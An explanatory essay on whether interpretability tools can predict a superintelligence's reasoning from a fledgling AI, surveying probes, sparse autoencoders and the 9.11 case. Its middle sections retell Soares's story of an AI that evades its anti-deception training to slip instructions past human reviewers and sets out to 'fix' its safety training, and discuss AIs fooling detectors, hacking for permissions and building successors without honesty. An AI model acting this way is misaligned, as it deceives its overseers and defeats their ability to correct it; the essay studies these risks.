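# Can interpretability let humans predict how a fledgling AI would reason as a superintelligence?

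## What is being asked, and what today's tools can read

Interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal workings. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. An automatic training process, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them until the program does well on its training tasks. The companies that make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude therefore know how they trained them, but mostly do not know how the chatbots arrive at their answers. Interpretability researchers try to find out by recording a network's activations (the numbers it computes while it handles one input), changing some of them, and seeing what happens to the output.

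Some people hope to use these methods on a harder problem. A superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, might be impossible to correct once it exists. But it would probably develop from a fledgling AI, a system still weak enough for people to study and correct. If researchers could read the fledgling well enough to tell how its more capable successor would reason, they could decide whether to trust the successor before it had any power to resist them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have heard a simpler version of this hope from people in the AI industry, that an AI cannot deceive developers who have full access to its "brain". They reject it in *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, a page of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The simpler version concerns a system that people watch while it thinks. Forecasting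 a successor's reasoning is harder because that reasoning has not happened yet.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual reason for looking inside a model instead of only testing it in many situations. Two models can produce the same outputs on every test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that breaks in unfamiliar conditions. A superintelligence would face conditions unfamiliar to everyone, so testing the fledgling might not reveal such a shortcut.

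### Three things one might forecast

Someone who asks how a successor will reason may want to know its particular decisions, such as which experiment it will run next or how it will reply to a given request. They may want to know the outcomes it will bring about, such as whether a disease gets cured or whether humans still run the power grid in ten years. Or they may want to know its underlying aims and habits of reasoning, such as whether it treats a human objection as a reason to stop or as an obstacle to get around.

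People can sometimes predict the outcome of an expert's work without predicting the steps. A client who hires a good accountant cannot predict which deductions the accountant will claim, since that would take the accountant's own knowledge, but can reasonably expect a lawful return and a smaller tax bill. That expectation depends on believing that the accountant is competent and is working for the client. If the accountant has other aims, the prediction fails, and the accountant's competence makes the result worse for the client.

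In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve ends. If he is right, we can't infer an AI's goals from its competence alone. He still describes several grounds for predicting a superintelligence's motivation. If its designers can give it a stable goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it develops from an existing mind, it may inherit that mind's motives. And some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. For example, an agent that wants something in the future usually has a reason to still exist then, so we can expect it to protect itself even if we don't know its final goal.

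This last kind of prediction doesn't require looking inside the system. Interpretability matters more for the other two, because it might show whether the designers got the goal they intended and what goals there are to inherit. Bostrom's example of inheritance is a digital copy of a human brain, and he warns that the copy's goals could become corrupted during copying or later enhancement. The same warning applies to a fledgling AI, where a trained network takes the place of the brain.

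*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A researcher who can make a network more polite but can't predict its behaviour may therefore meet the definition. The definition also concerns only the network being studied, so even a researcher who could predict that network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs would still have to show that the knowledge carries over to a successor.

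### Four routes from fledgling to superintelligence

How much of what interpretability finds in a fledgling AI still holds later depends on how the AI grows. The route that changes the model least is to give the same weights more time to think. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this inference-time scaling. Developers let a model spend more computing power on intermediate steps before it gives its final answer, which has considerably improved performance on hard problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. The weights don't change, so whatever researchers have established about them remains true. But the model's own earlier text becomes part of its input, and over a long chain of steps this can produce activations that nobody recorded when the chains were short.

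Further training changes a model's weights. Barez and colleagues point out that an earlier evaluation then describes only a "previous snapshot", and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change without any change in measured performance. How serious this is depends on the amount of training. After a light adjustment, most of the network may be nearly unchanged, and researchers can compare its internals before and after.

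A new, larger model starts from fresh weights. The old model's four-thousandth neuron has no counterpart in the new one, and a detector built for the old model's activations usually won't fit because the new model's lists of numbers have a different length. The two models have similar training data and methods, and the new model's data may include text or code that the old one wrote. Applying a finding from the old model to the new one requires assuming that different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. Barez and colleagues count this idea, known as universality, among the field's core hypotheses that nobody has rigorously proved, and they note that an intervention that steers one model may fail on another.

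Finally, the fledgling might redesign itself, and the result might not be a familiar kind of neural network. Bostrom imagines software agents that swap memories, download skills and radically alter their cognitive architecture. He suggests it might make more sense to identify such agents by their final values than by their personalities or memories. If any findings from interpreting the fledgling still held after such a change, they would be the findings about its aims.

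So extra thinking time is the only route that leaves the studied model unchanged. In practice, developers combine the routes, and a model that gets more time to think has often been trained further in how to use it.

### What the tools read

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result back. One of the standard steps, in its original form, looks like this:

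$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here $h$ is the list for one word. The tables of numbers $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the lists $b_1$ and $b_2$ are weights, which are the same for every input. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ is the activation of one neuron, so a neuron is just a place in the network where a single number appears. Other components, called attention heads, carry information from one word's list to another's.

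Early attempts to find out what each neuron stands for ran into trouble because many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers came to think that combinations of neurons stand for concepts instead. The writer Scott Alexander gives a toy version in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten: neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons give only three pairs, but a hundred give 4,950. Researchers call a pattern of activations that they take to stand for one concept a feature. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks store far more features than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. Geometrically, a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Nearly right angles are good enough if few concepts are active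 at once.

Superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues stress that neurons with several meanings do not prove it, since such neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

To detect a concept they have chosen in advance, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Alexander's example again uses three neurons. Suppose their average activations over many texts about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35). This average can serve as the "cat direction". To score a new text, one multiplies each of its activations by the matching number in the cat direction and adds the results. Activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) score 0.70 and (0, 0.9, 0.1) score 0.035, so the first text is probably about cats and the second is not. Real probes work in thousands of dimensions and learn from labelled examples with and without the concept.

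A probe takes little compute and is often accurate, but it has two limits that matter for forecasting. First, it depends on the examples used to train it. A network may have one pattern for cats as pets and another for cats in biology, and a probe trained on examples of one may miss the other. Second, a probe finds correlations, so it can recover a concept from the activations even if the network doesn't use that concept for anything. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to strengthen or suppress the pattern and check whether the output changes accordingly.

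When researchers don't know in advance which concepts to look for, they can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to convert the activations into a much longer list of numbers, almost all zeros, from which it can reconstruct the original. With luck, each entry in the list stands for one concept. The method caused great excitement in 2023 and some disappointment since. Alexander recounts that different teams got different lists from the same model, and that an entry that seemed to mean "God" turned out to respond to many kinds of vaguely awe-inspiring text. Newer tools, called activation verbalizers, are AIs trained to describe another model's activations in plain English. Their descriptions are easy to read but can be guesses.

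All of these tools read activations. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that most interpretability work does the same. Researchers study what an AI is thinking but leave aside why it thinks it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the second question harder, and it concerns the weights. This matters for forecasts because activations exist only for inputs that somebody has run, whereas the weights determine what the network will do with any input. A prediction of how a model will behave in situations unlike those of its training and testing is therefore a claim about the weights, even if all the evidence comes from activations.

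Researchers can correctly identify which concepts are active in a model and still misjudge what those concepts are doing. In a case that Alexander takes from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions, and features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. When Anthropic suppressed these features, the model became more aggressive. Apparently they had been restraining the model rather than driving the misconduct, as part of thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

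### A wrong answer about 9.9 and 9.11

Yudkowsky and Soares recount the best-known success of this kind of reading, a demonstration by the independent research lab Transluce. In 2024 people on the internet noticed that leading chatbots were answering that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce had been studying Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta. The lab had built a rough dictionary of the model's neurons by gathering statistics on which words and sentences activated each neuron most strongly, then training another AI to summarise the results in English.

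The researchers asked the model whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and it answered 9.11. They looked up which activations had been especially strong, particularly at the word "bigger". Summaries of some of the strongest mentioned the attacks of 11 September 2001, dates in general, or Bible verses. These associations make sense of the mistake, because 11 September comes after 9 September, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9. When the researchers suppressed the activations for dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

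Yudkowsky writes that he applauded as soon as the demonstration ended, because he had never seen anyone debug a language model's thought directly. The demonstration is impressive because suppressing the activations linked to dates and verses gave good evidence that they helped to produce the wrong answer, at least on this question and in this model. Without that step, the link to dates and verses would have been only a plausible story about a correlation.

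The demonstration doesn't explain, however, how the model compares two numbers when it gets them right, or what in the weights activates concepts related to scripture during a question about arithmetic. Yudkowsky remarks that knowing some related meanings for millions of activations is not the same as knowing everything about the meaning of even one, and that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line program. He contrasts the model with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because its engineers could have said exactly what every number in it meant.

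Dates and Bible verses may not fully explain the error. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) studied almost the same mistake in the same Llama model, with 9.8 in place of 9.9, and explained it quite differently. The model was wrong every time in a question-and-answer format and right every time in a plainer format. Each format was run a thousand times, but the model was set to always pick its likeliest next word, so the runs are nearly repeats of one another. Sandoval then copied the attention patterns of the tenth of the model's 32 layers from a plain-format run into a failing one. This removed the error, and copying in the other direction produced it. The repair required at least eight of that layer's sixteen even-numbered attention heads, and any eight worked. On this account, the prompt's format causes the error by strengthening features that detect the format at the expense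 of features that compare magnitudes.

Both accounts could be true, since the question-and-answer format may introduce the dates. But each account comes with a repair that works, and the repairs point to different causes, so we can't tell from a successful repair alone why the model went wrong.

Sandoval's results also allow a small test of whether an explanation of one error predicts others. If the model mistakes decimals for dates or verses, it should also get 8.7 and 8.12 wrong, since 12 August comes after 7 August, and likewise 3.4 and 3.25. Sandoval tried both pairs, and the model answered correctly in both formats. Treating 9.11 as a special case because of the September 11 attacks would limit the explanation to a single number, and the model also failed on 10.9 and 10.11 in the question-and-answer format. Sandoval's own repair generalizes no better, since it fixed only one of the two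 pairs that showed the error. This is one paper and five pairs of numbers, so I would not put much weight on it if a larger study were available.

### How reliable the techniques are

The broadest recent assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues call current interpretability techniques unreliable. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, partly because models spread information so widely across their neurons that it is hard to tell which parts are responsible for what. The techniques also require major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly.

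The survey by Barez and colleagues, nine months later, gives a similar picture in more technical detail. An explanation may capture one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Most methods for tracing a computation through a network explain how it produced a single token (a word or part of a word). It remains hard to explain behaviour that unfolds over a long answer, as a plan would.

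Bengio and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about catching problems in AI systems than about ruling them out. They write that monitors of a model's internal computation can be an efficient way to detect deception, although current ones lack robustness and reliability. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Developers also cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model.

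## The view that reading a young AI's thoughts would not reveal how it will reason later

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, argue against relying on today's interpretability tools, partly because the tools are weak. They also think that even an accurate reading of a young AI could leave people badly wrong about the AI it becomes, because the mature AI may reach harmful conclusions by steps it took every day for harmless purposes when it was young. Soares made this argument through a story, *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023).

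Soares wrote it after talking with researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that developers could simply train an AI not to be deceptive. This plan has two well-known problems. If developers can't recognise the beginnings of a deceptive plan inside the AI, they can penalise only its deceptive outputs. If they can recognise and penalise those beginnings, the AI may learn to plan in ways that their tools can't read. Soares takes both problems seriously but thinks there is a deeper one, and he warns readers that deception is only an example of it.

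### The story of the delayed experiments

Soares's "fledgeling" AI is trying to design something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, as a step towards operations that would enhance human brains. It plans experiments that people carry out in a biology laboratory. The developers had meant it to assist human engineers, but it made much more progress on its own, and with competitors close behind, they let it work alone. They have trained it against deceptive outputs, and it has developed internal mechanisms that detect early signs of deceptive thinking and shut that thinking down. Soares describes its reasoning as many threads running side by side, and admits that this picture is humanlike.

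One thread is assembling an unusually long set of instructions for the laboratory. It starts another thread to look for what might go wrong by simplifying the plan and then looking for flaws in the simple version, a method that has recently worked well twice. (Soares compares this to reducing a detailed battle plan to "order one soldier to attack a battalion", which makes the problem obvious.) The first search finds a case in which very long instructions caused trouble on a parallel computer, so the AI plans some redundancy. A deeper search finds that the laboratory has taken longer to begin work when the instructions were longer, and that the delays have grown faster than the length. Extrapolating, the AI estimates a more than 1% chance that this set will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

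The delays actually occur because human operators read long instructions before the laboratory acts on them, and they often discard the longest. The AI doesn't know this, partly because the developers kept interrupted cases out of its memory to avoid teaching it to resist interruption. It remembers only delays that ended with the work going ahead, so it has no evidence that a rejection would be harmless. The developers also trained it to be very careful about accidents that tie up large resources, so it can't ignore the estimate.

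Without the aversion, the AI might now ask how to word the instructions so that nobody reviews them, but that thought sets off the mechanism. It can't think of the delays as the result of review either, because its training treated that thought as a precursor to deception. It can still treat a delay as an obstacle and try to remove it, a habit that developers can't eliminate without ruining the AI as a problem-solver. In one thread, it tries to compress the instructions. In another, it compares past instructions with their delays and finds that the delays depend on the instructions' novelty as well as their length, and correlate with the style of the questions operators ask that day. This second thread stalls when the next thoughts would be about the operators' suspicions.

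A monitoring thread detects only that useful work has stopped. It restarts the work, which stalls again. It then tries a related method that has also done well lately, translating the problem into an abstract format and solving it there. The format resembles a graph, with points joined by weighted lines and a goal to reach. The AI has practised on such graphs with strategy games and network routing. It translates the laboratory problem faithfully, using points for the operators and weights for how carefully they tend to check its work. A brute-force search then finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the long request only after a dozen or so much smaller ones.

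The AI now has a plan for getting its instructions past the reviewers. No step in forming the plan triggered the aversion, which had never had to work on graphs. Extending the aversion to graphs might have made the AI worse at strategy games and routing.

In the next step of Soares's story, the monitoring thread translates the solution back into laboratory terms to find out why the original thread failed. Every step translates cleanly, so the original thread can't have failed for lack of knowledge. This surprises the AI, so it examines its own thinking and discovers that its thoughts don't run normally on certain topics. It sees this effect of its safety training as a malfunction and sets threads to work on fixing it.

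### What a reading of the young AI would have found

Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, and expects real AI reasoning to be stranger and much harder to read. But an AI that designs new organisms has to organise its thinking somehow, and he argues that any set of mental tools powerful enough for the job will combine in ways its makers didn't intend. The objection that a real AI wouldn't think in graphs rules out only one way this could happen.

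In his view, the AI deceives its operators because deceiving them would in fact help it get what it is pursuing, so deception isn't a property that some thoughts have and others lack. That deception would help is a fact about the world, and an AI that is good at finding and using helpful facts will tend to find this one too. Developers can train it to avoid openly deceptive thoughts without much harm to its other abilities, but training it to stop combining useful methods in new ways would cripple it.

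If researchers had read, with perfect accuracy, every thought this AI had during training, they would have found a method for simplifying plans, a method for restating problems, a graph search and a strong aversion to deception. None of these findings would have been alarming. To forecast the deception, they would also have needed to know what these methods would do together in a situation that had not yet come up.

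Training an AI gradually doesn't guarantee early signs of deception either. The AI can develop a method in small steps on problems that don't involve deception, then first use it to deceive when the method is mature. Soares therefore regards early success at making an AI honest as weak evidence about its later behaviour. He compares relying on that success to inferring, from people's refusal to stab a hundred civilians in a lineup, that they would never drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands.

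His extreme case is an AI that decides it isn't clever enough for a task and writes another AI to do it. Leaving its aversion to deception out of the new system isn't a deceptive act, and a detector trained to catch thoughts about manipulating people might not respond. A fledgling with a spotless record could therefore produce a successor with no aversion to deception.

The story is less convincing as an argument against monitoring an AI while it works. At the moment of the deception, the AI's activations contained a graph in which some points represented operators and some weights represented their vigilance. People who could read the graph and knew what it referred to would have had good reason to worry. A commenter on the post noted that the delays served as a stand-in for the forbidden observation that the reviewers were suspicious. To catch that, monitors would have to look beyond concepts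 that resemble deception to anything that carries the same information. This would be very difficult, but the thoughts would at least be there to read, unlike the future thoughts a forecaster has to predict.

### Why problem-solving might outgrow good behaviour

The argument also depends on the AI's general methods carrying over to new situations better than its aversions do. Soares gave a reason to expect this in an exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023).

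They imagined a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. It learns to predict text so well that it can continue the work of a human AI safety researcher called Alice. Karnofsky chose this set-up because it seemed unusually safe. Alice wouldn't do anything terrible, so a faithful imitation of her shouldn't either.

Soares thought it would probably go wrong anyway. To predict what Alice does at the edge of human knowledge, the model needs habits such as removing obstacles, gathering knowledge that may help later and asking what she is really trying to achieve. Human writing contains many examples of these habits, and they are useful for almost any goal. If the model applies them badly in a new situation, it can detect that it is making no progress and correct itself.

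Alice's decency is harder to learn from the same text. She doesn't murder strangers to pay for her research, but somebody who secretly wanted to conquer the world wouldn't either, because it would be a poor strategy. A model can therefore predict her behavior correctly throughout its training data while being wrong about why she behaves well. If it is wrong, nothing corrects the error when it reaches situations that Alice never faced.

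Karnofsky accepted that this could happen but thought it much less likely than Soares did. He suspected that a realistic amount of training could teach a model to avoid obviously terrible acts, and that a system could do excellent research without much reflection on its own goals. Soares was about 85% confident in his view, largely from playing both sides of an imaginary game in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong and the other proposes training data that would have prevented it. He suspected this answer was frustrating, and it is, because other people can't check how well he plays. Karnofsky could imagine more detailed thinking justifying perhaps 70% confidence, but he doubted that Soares had thought about the matter as well as Soares believed.

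Karnofsky proposed a test: Soares should change his mind if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 began to do insightful research on alignment (the problem of making AIs pursue what people intend) while still seeming silly and unreflective in other ways. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thinks much of the alignment research other people find promising is hopeless.

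### Two ways to avoid the problem

Soares sees two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI that really couldn't further its goals by deceiving its operators, so however hard it thought about whether to deceive them, the correct answer would always be no. Or they could build an AI that could further its goals through deception but never combines its thoughts in a way that leads it to notice and exploit this.

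He thinks that people who expect honesty training to work are relying on the AI never combining harmless patterns of thought into deception. He doesn't call this impossible, but says "you've got to understand that mind pretty dang well". The developers would need to know which patterns of thought the AI has and how it recombines them, well enough to notice when it starts towards deception using patterns that are safe elsewhere. They would probably also have to restrict the subjects it thinks about, make it alert them whenever a clever new combination sharply raised its expected chance of success, and employ a large, competent staff to review each case.

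The best-known reply comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety. He thinks the AI in the example was bound to fail because it applies all its intelligence to the laboratory work and none to being honest. Its honesty consists only of blocks on certain thoughts, which a clever enough system will get around. Byrnes asks readers to imagine an AI that wants to be honest as much as it wants to succeed in the laboratory, and endorses this desire on reflection. Such an AI would search its own plans for subtle deception and be pleased to find and remove it.

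Byrnes also sketched how such a desire could arise in an AI that learns somewhat as people do. Someone who burns a hand on a stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it, and then the thought of wanting to touch it, because wanting to makes touching it more likely. That person now has a preference about their own preferences. Another commenter objected that touching a stove is one simple act, while deception takes countless forms. The AI would first have to work out what its aversions to these different forms had in common, and by then it might regard them as obstacles to its real work.

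Byrnes agreed that this could happen but saw no reason why it must. Two desires that compete can stay in balance, and he gave a standard kind of example:

$$U = \log A + \log B$$

Let $A$ be the AI's success in the laboratory and $B$ its honesty, and suppose for simplicity that each is proportional to the effort the AI puts into it. The AI then does best by dividing a fixed amount of effort equally between them. As $B$ approaches zero, $\log B$ falls without limit, so no realistic amount of laboratory success could make up for abandoning honesty altogether. If this AI considered deleting its desire for honesty, it would judge the change by its current formula and reject it.

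So an AI with a lasting desire for honesty is possible, but Byrnes acknowledges that the formula doesn't tell anyone how to train one. Developers who punish deception also punish getting caught, and the AI may learn only to avoid getting caught. He also points out that most people find ice cream rewarding, yet some endorse their desire for it and others resist it as an unwelcome urge.

A further comment uses an analogy to show how an AI that cared about honesty might have handled the graph. The people running a business believe that certain rules are unbreakable. A colleague proposes to represent their plans as paths through a set of points, search the paths by brute force and hire contractors to carry out whatever the search finds, so that nobody in the firm does anything wrong. People who cared about the rules would recognise this as a way around them. An AI that cared about honesty in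 the same way would check its graph solution for deception before using it.

Byrnes's reply is a good answer to the story as Soares tells it, but a weaker answer to his wider claim. Soares already accepts that an AI would solve the problem if deception didn't serve its goals, and an AI that truly values honesty would meet that condition. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about how hard such an AI is to create. On Byrnes's view, interpretability researchers would need evidence that the AI would defend its honesty if it found a way around it, and finding no deceptive thoughts isn't enough to show that.

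### Asking the AI to report its own thoughts

Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, raised a different objection after reading a draft. He said that most people who hope to make AI non-deceptive plan to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, rather than simply penalising deceptive behaviour. If that succeeded, the AI in the story would tell its operators about the graph and what it was for. Xu also thought that this AI had merely failed to understand the consequences of its own actions, and he wondered why it would take such an exotic route around its aversion when a more mundane one should work.

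Soares agreed that the last question was fair, but argued that training an AI to report honestly runs into much the same trouble as training it not to deceive. Shallow training doesn't carry over to new situations as well as the AI's abilities do. The AI may understand its own internals well and not care to report them, and making it care deeply about anything in particular is the difficult part. He also said he had met researchers at major labs who do propose just penalising deception.

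Soares had already discussed a more developed version of the reporting idea in a July 2022 review of alignment plans. This version, called eliciting latent knowledge, trains a second system alongside the AI to extract what the AI knows. His main worry was that the second system would stop working when it was most needed. He asks readers to imagine scientists scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution. The scientists decode the visual cortex and keep up well as far as the primates. Then one species invents language and abstract mathematics, and tools that could show what an animal was visualising are little use for reading its thoughts about topology. The second system could fail in a similar way at what Soares calls the sharp left turn, a hypothesised point at which an AI's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment doesn't.

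If the second system did keep up, it would have to be very capable itself, so people would need some way to know that its reports were honest. Even honest reports might come too late for training to fix the problems they revealed. Humans gained much of their power through culture, without waiting for their genes to change, and an AI might likewise gain abilities outside the training process that its developers control.

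The comparison with evolution is strongest if an AI's concepts change abruptly. If they changed slowly, researchers could keep retraining the thought-reader. Soares acknowledges this when he criticizes the plan for assuming slow progress through ordinary training.

### Reading a mind, understanding it and changing it

*Deep Deceptiveness* argues that an AI can act on the fact that deceiving its operators would be useful without ever explicitly thinking so. People who hope to catch a deceptive AI by reading its thoughts assume that it would have to think this at least once, so they might not catch it. In their 2025 companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares also ask what people would do after catching a deceptive AI.

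The developers could train the AI until the alarm stopped going off. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to teach the AI to hide its thoughts from the detector, because hiding them is much easier to learn than wanting what humans want. The AI would still have a reason to turn against its operators, because its preferences would differ from theirs and it would get more of what it prefers by subverting them. An alarm is evidence of a problem but doesn't give developers a way to build an AI without that problem.

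Current AIs sometimes make up answers and state them confidently, which people call hallucination. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no engineer is close to understanding exactly which mechanisms cause this, or to removing them. They expect removing the "deceptive" parts of an AI to be harder still.

They don't think AI monitors avoid the problem either. A monitor too weak to be dangerous will probably struggle to understand a stronger AI's thoughts, as human scientists do. One clever enough to understand them may itself be dangerous, so people would first have to solve the same problem for the monitor.

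Much of this argument depends on what people do. Developers could keep a detector out of training, so that the AI is not directly trained to fool it, and treat an alarm as a reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that everyone would stop. They may be right, but that is a prediction about companies and governments, and it could come true even if the detector worked perfectly.

In the same companion to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare interpretability researchers to biochemists taking apart a complex organism that nobody designed. They "would guess" that the field is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it would need to be to tackle the big problems in AI. That range spans a factor of a hundred, and nobody has a unit for how far along a science is, so the figure is better read as strong pessimism than as a measurement. They also guess that, as of early 2025, interpretability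 had about 0.1% as many people as the work of making AIs more capable, and about 0.01% as much funding.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that researchers understand AIs at too low a level to explain how they reason. Engineers know exactly what arithmetic a network performs, just as physicists know the laws that govern every part of a car. But explaining how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds requires describing gears, not quantum fields. Biologists understand living things far better than anyone understands AIs, even though AI researchers can read every number in a network and biologists can't read the position of every atom in an organism. Biology is much older and better funded, which explains part of the difference. Yudkowsky and Soares take the rest as a sign that interpretability is hard.

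### Why they still want the research

About ten years before writing this, Yudkowsky and Soares told a major philanthropic foundation that it should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to. The foundation didn't, but the two would still recommend it. They gave this advice partly for practical reasons. Established researchers could move into the field if someone paid them, and a grantmaker could tell good work from bad more easily there than in Yudkowsky and Soares's own, more theoretical research.

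In his 2022 review, Soares supported interpretability work but didn't expect it to be enough. He wrote that it would solve the hardest problems only if the tools kept working on fairly difficult concepts after the AI's abilities had taken off, the AI happened to have a design that people could aim at a goal of their choosing, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do the aiming. He was sceptical about all of this, but he thought better tools would help even if they fell short, by making some other plan more effective. Forecasting would require less than he asks for, because people deciding whether to let a fledgling AI grow have to understand it but don't have to know how to repair it.

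Soares also expects that if people fully understood today's language models, they would be fascinated and horrified to find a mass of coincidences and improvised tricks, like the decades-old workarounds in a large computer program that seems from outside to run smoothly. He thinks that when the models are given a target, they aren't doing anything close to caring about it in a way that would still turn out well if they became far more powerful. If he is right, people who succeeded in reading a fledgling AI's thoughts might not find a tidy set of goals from which to predict its successor's goals.

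A tangled system wastes effort and makes mistakes, so researchers who understood it well enough to aim it could probably also make it more capable. Soares guesses that the gains in capability would come first. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, also from 2023, he therefore recommends that researchers keep some findings private once they could significantly advance AI. He didn't think the field was near that point, and he wanted the field to grow. A commenter replied that secrecy would do more harm than he assumed, because tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. The commenter would accept AI progress arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models.

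Soares describes evidence of understanding that would impress him. Researchers would write small programs by hand that do some of what only trained AIs can do now. They would predict an AI's strange errors before anyone observed them. Several teams with this kind of record would have competing theories of how AI minds would work at larger scale. Officials could then listen to the scientists and decide which AIs were safe to make more capable. Without such a science, he expects officials to hear a range of confident claims they have no way to judge.

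Even a good theory would face a first real test. Soares imagines a country considering a man called Bob as its dictator. The citizens first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople could still have beaten him up or refused him the job, so they haven't learned much about what he will do with an army. Researchers could try to put an AI into the state of mind it would have if it really could seize power. Their success would depend on their theory of how it thinks, which they would be using outside the conditions in which they had tested it. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries, with only small anomalies such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but it would give wrong results for a payload sent to a distant planet at close to the speed of light.

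## The view that neural networks can be fully understood in time

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is at most a fiftieth of the way to where it needs to be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more hopeful. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that he would bet strongly that within five to ten years the field will become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI.

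He compares the goal to a very precise MRI scan. Developers would scan a model for a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or weaknesses that let users trick it into ignoring its safety training. They would correct the faults with further training, then scan again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei argues that developers can't predict misbehaviour because they can't see the mechanisms that would produce it. They can test a model by talking to it, but this reveals only the failures that someone provokes, and it is especially bad at detecting deception. Amodei compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists. He thinks that if developers could see the mechanisms, they could set limits on the errors a model might make, and perhaps block all the tricks users play on it instead of discovering them one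 at a time.

Even if opacity prevents prediction today, removing it might not be enough to make prediction possible. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere well and still can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next month. Amodei's plan would scan each new model, so it doesn't depend on long-range forecasts. But the scan would come too late for people who want to know how a superintelligence would reason before anyone builds it.

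By 2025 Anthropic's researchers could follow some short chains of reasoning in a model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, and the features for "Texas" and "capital" together activated one for Austin. In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others tried to identify it. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. However, these teams knew the model had a fault, and developers examining an ordinary model don't know whether there is one to find.

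Amodei also has a partial answer to the worry that training a model against a detector teaches it to evade the detector. He wants developers to avoid training an important model directly on the scan's results. He also wants them to consult the scan sparingly when deciding how to change the training, because each use leaks a little information about how to pass it.

He was less comfortable about the timing. He thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so a scan that took ten years to develop would arrive well after the systems it was most needed for. He favoured restricting chip exports to China partly because a lead of a year or two might give interpretability time to catch up.

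### The cat-and-car neuron

In 2025 Amodei believed that most neurons in a language model mixed unrelated concepts, and that sparse autoencoders were the way to separate them. Anthropic had used them to find over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, though he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most of this mixing was never there. The paper is partly a retraction, because Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that helped persuade the field of superposition.

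One of that paper's examples was a neuron in InceptionV1, Google's 2014 image-recognition network. The neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers took it as a standard example of a network storing unrelated things together. Cammarata had seen the pictures hundreds of times, but he went back to them and spent a few seconds asking what they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape. The neuron also responds to fox faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He later revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

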